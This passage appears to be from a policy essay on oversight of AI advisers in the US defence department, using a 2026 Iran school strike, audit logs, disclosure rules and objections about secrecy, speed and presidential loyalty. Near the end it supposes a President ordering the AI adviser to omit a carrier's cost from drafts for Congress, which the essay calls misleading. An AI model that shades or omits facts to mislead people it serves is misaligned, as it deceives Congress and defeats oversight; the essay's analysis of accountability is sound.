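- Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role Claude had played, if any. The Next Web reported this in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026).

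Kane and Chaudhry criticize how fast the Pentagon has adopted AI, but they think the evidence so far points to old intelligence and disconnected databases, not to a specific AI error. This is compatible with what the officials told Bloomberg, because people can rely too much on a system that accurately repeats an outdated record.

The Pentagon opened an investigation into the Iran school strike in March. The military put off a related review of the intelligence, according to a CNN report relayed in the Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the investigation's findings on July 13 (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The department still hadn't released them by November 26, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

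An outsider would have learned little about this strike from most of the five rules. A public register would have listed Maven as a tool for finding targets, which was already widely known. A second model would probably have made the same mistake if it had used the same old images. A notice about a new version would have helped only if the new version had caused the mistake. An office responsible for protecting civilians might have objected in advance, but it would have needed enough people to examine 1,000 targets in a day.

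The disclosure rule might have helped prevent the strike if the software had displayed the date of the latest image beside each target, since even an officer in a hurry can read a date. But to find out afterward what went wrong, an outsider would need the log. It could show which record identified the building as a target, how old the images were, whether Claude had summarized them, and who approved the strike. It could also show how long anyone had the images open, which would be some evidence for or against overreliance.

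Even a perfect log would not show why nobody corrected the old record, since that failure may have occurred years earlier in another database. The log would also help only if someone outside the chain of command had a right to read it. If an inspector general and a few cleared members of Congress had that right, they could check the Pentagon's account without publishing its intelligence. Amodei could then also have gotten an answer, at least about his own company's model.

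### Secrecy, speed and loyalty

One objection to these rules is that advisers speak more freely in private. The Air Force got honest advice from RAND partly because few other people heard it. An official who questions a language model needs similar protection, even though the model doesn't. She may not ask what the worst thing about a tanker is if she thinks a hostile committee will read the question.

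Auditors could leave an official's exploratory questions closed and open only the runs that went into a recommendation, but the log should still show how many times she asked. Suppose the adviser recommends new tankers in only 10% of runs. An official who wants that answer and tries 20 times has an 88% chance of getting it at least once. A Secretary who learns that he was given one of 20 answers will want to know about the other 19. Showing the count doesn't require publishing her questions. Some candor would still be lost, because she can't be sure that the closed records will stay closed.

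A second objection is that shared control slows decisions. A five-day comment period hardly matters for a tanker that will fly for 15 years, but it would be absurd for an air strike. When an officer has only minutes to decide, the department has to test the system beforehand and read the log afterward. Skipping the tests can be deadly. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in a largely automatic mode shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three airmen. Kane and Chaudhry cite a later finding that the operators had no way to question the system when its assumptions no longer held.

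Shared control can also blur responsibility. If five offices approve a new version and it fails, each can blame the other four. Schmitz and Bryson call arrangements in which responsibility disappears "ethics sinks". They argue that these arrangements result from choices about the technology and the organization, and aren't an inevitable result of using AI. They want clear lines of human accountability and a way for the people who work with an AI system to check that it works. Their argument is theoretical and they don't test it on any agency, but it suggests a sensible division of roles. Several offices should be able to see a new version, object to it and delay it, while one named official makes the decision and answers for it.

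The last objection is that an adviser that answers to everyone may obstruct the program voters elected a President to carry out. The sociologist Max Weber's ideal civil servant carried out a superior's order as if he agreed with it, and a President might reasonably expect the same from software. The administration has applied a similar principle to vendors. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the June memorandum orders the department to end contracts with companies that limit how it uses their technology.

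A President is entitled to choose the goals, pick the advisers and reject their advice. But Americans also elect Congress, which approves spending and writes laws that the President must carry out. Schmitz and Bryson add that a civil service must also keep the state working well beyond the next election. They think this depends partly on officials having different convictions, so that some question a bad instruction. A department that replaces many of those officials with one model may lose that protection, whoever is President.

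Suppose the President tells the department's AI adviser to assume that the country needs 11 aircraft carriers. That is a legitimate policy choice, which Congress can dispute if it knows about it. If the President tells the adviser to leave the cost of the eleventh carrier out of anything it drafts for Congress, that goes beyond loyalty, because it uses the adviser to mislead people it also serves. None of the three federal memos would require the department to tell Congress about either instruction.
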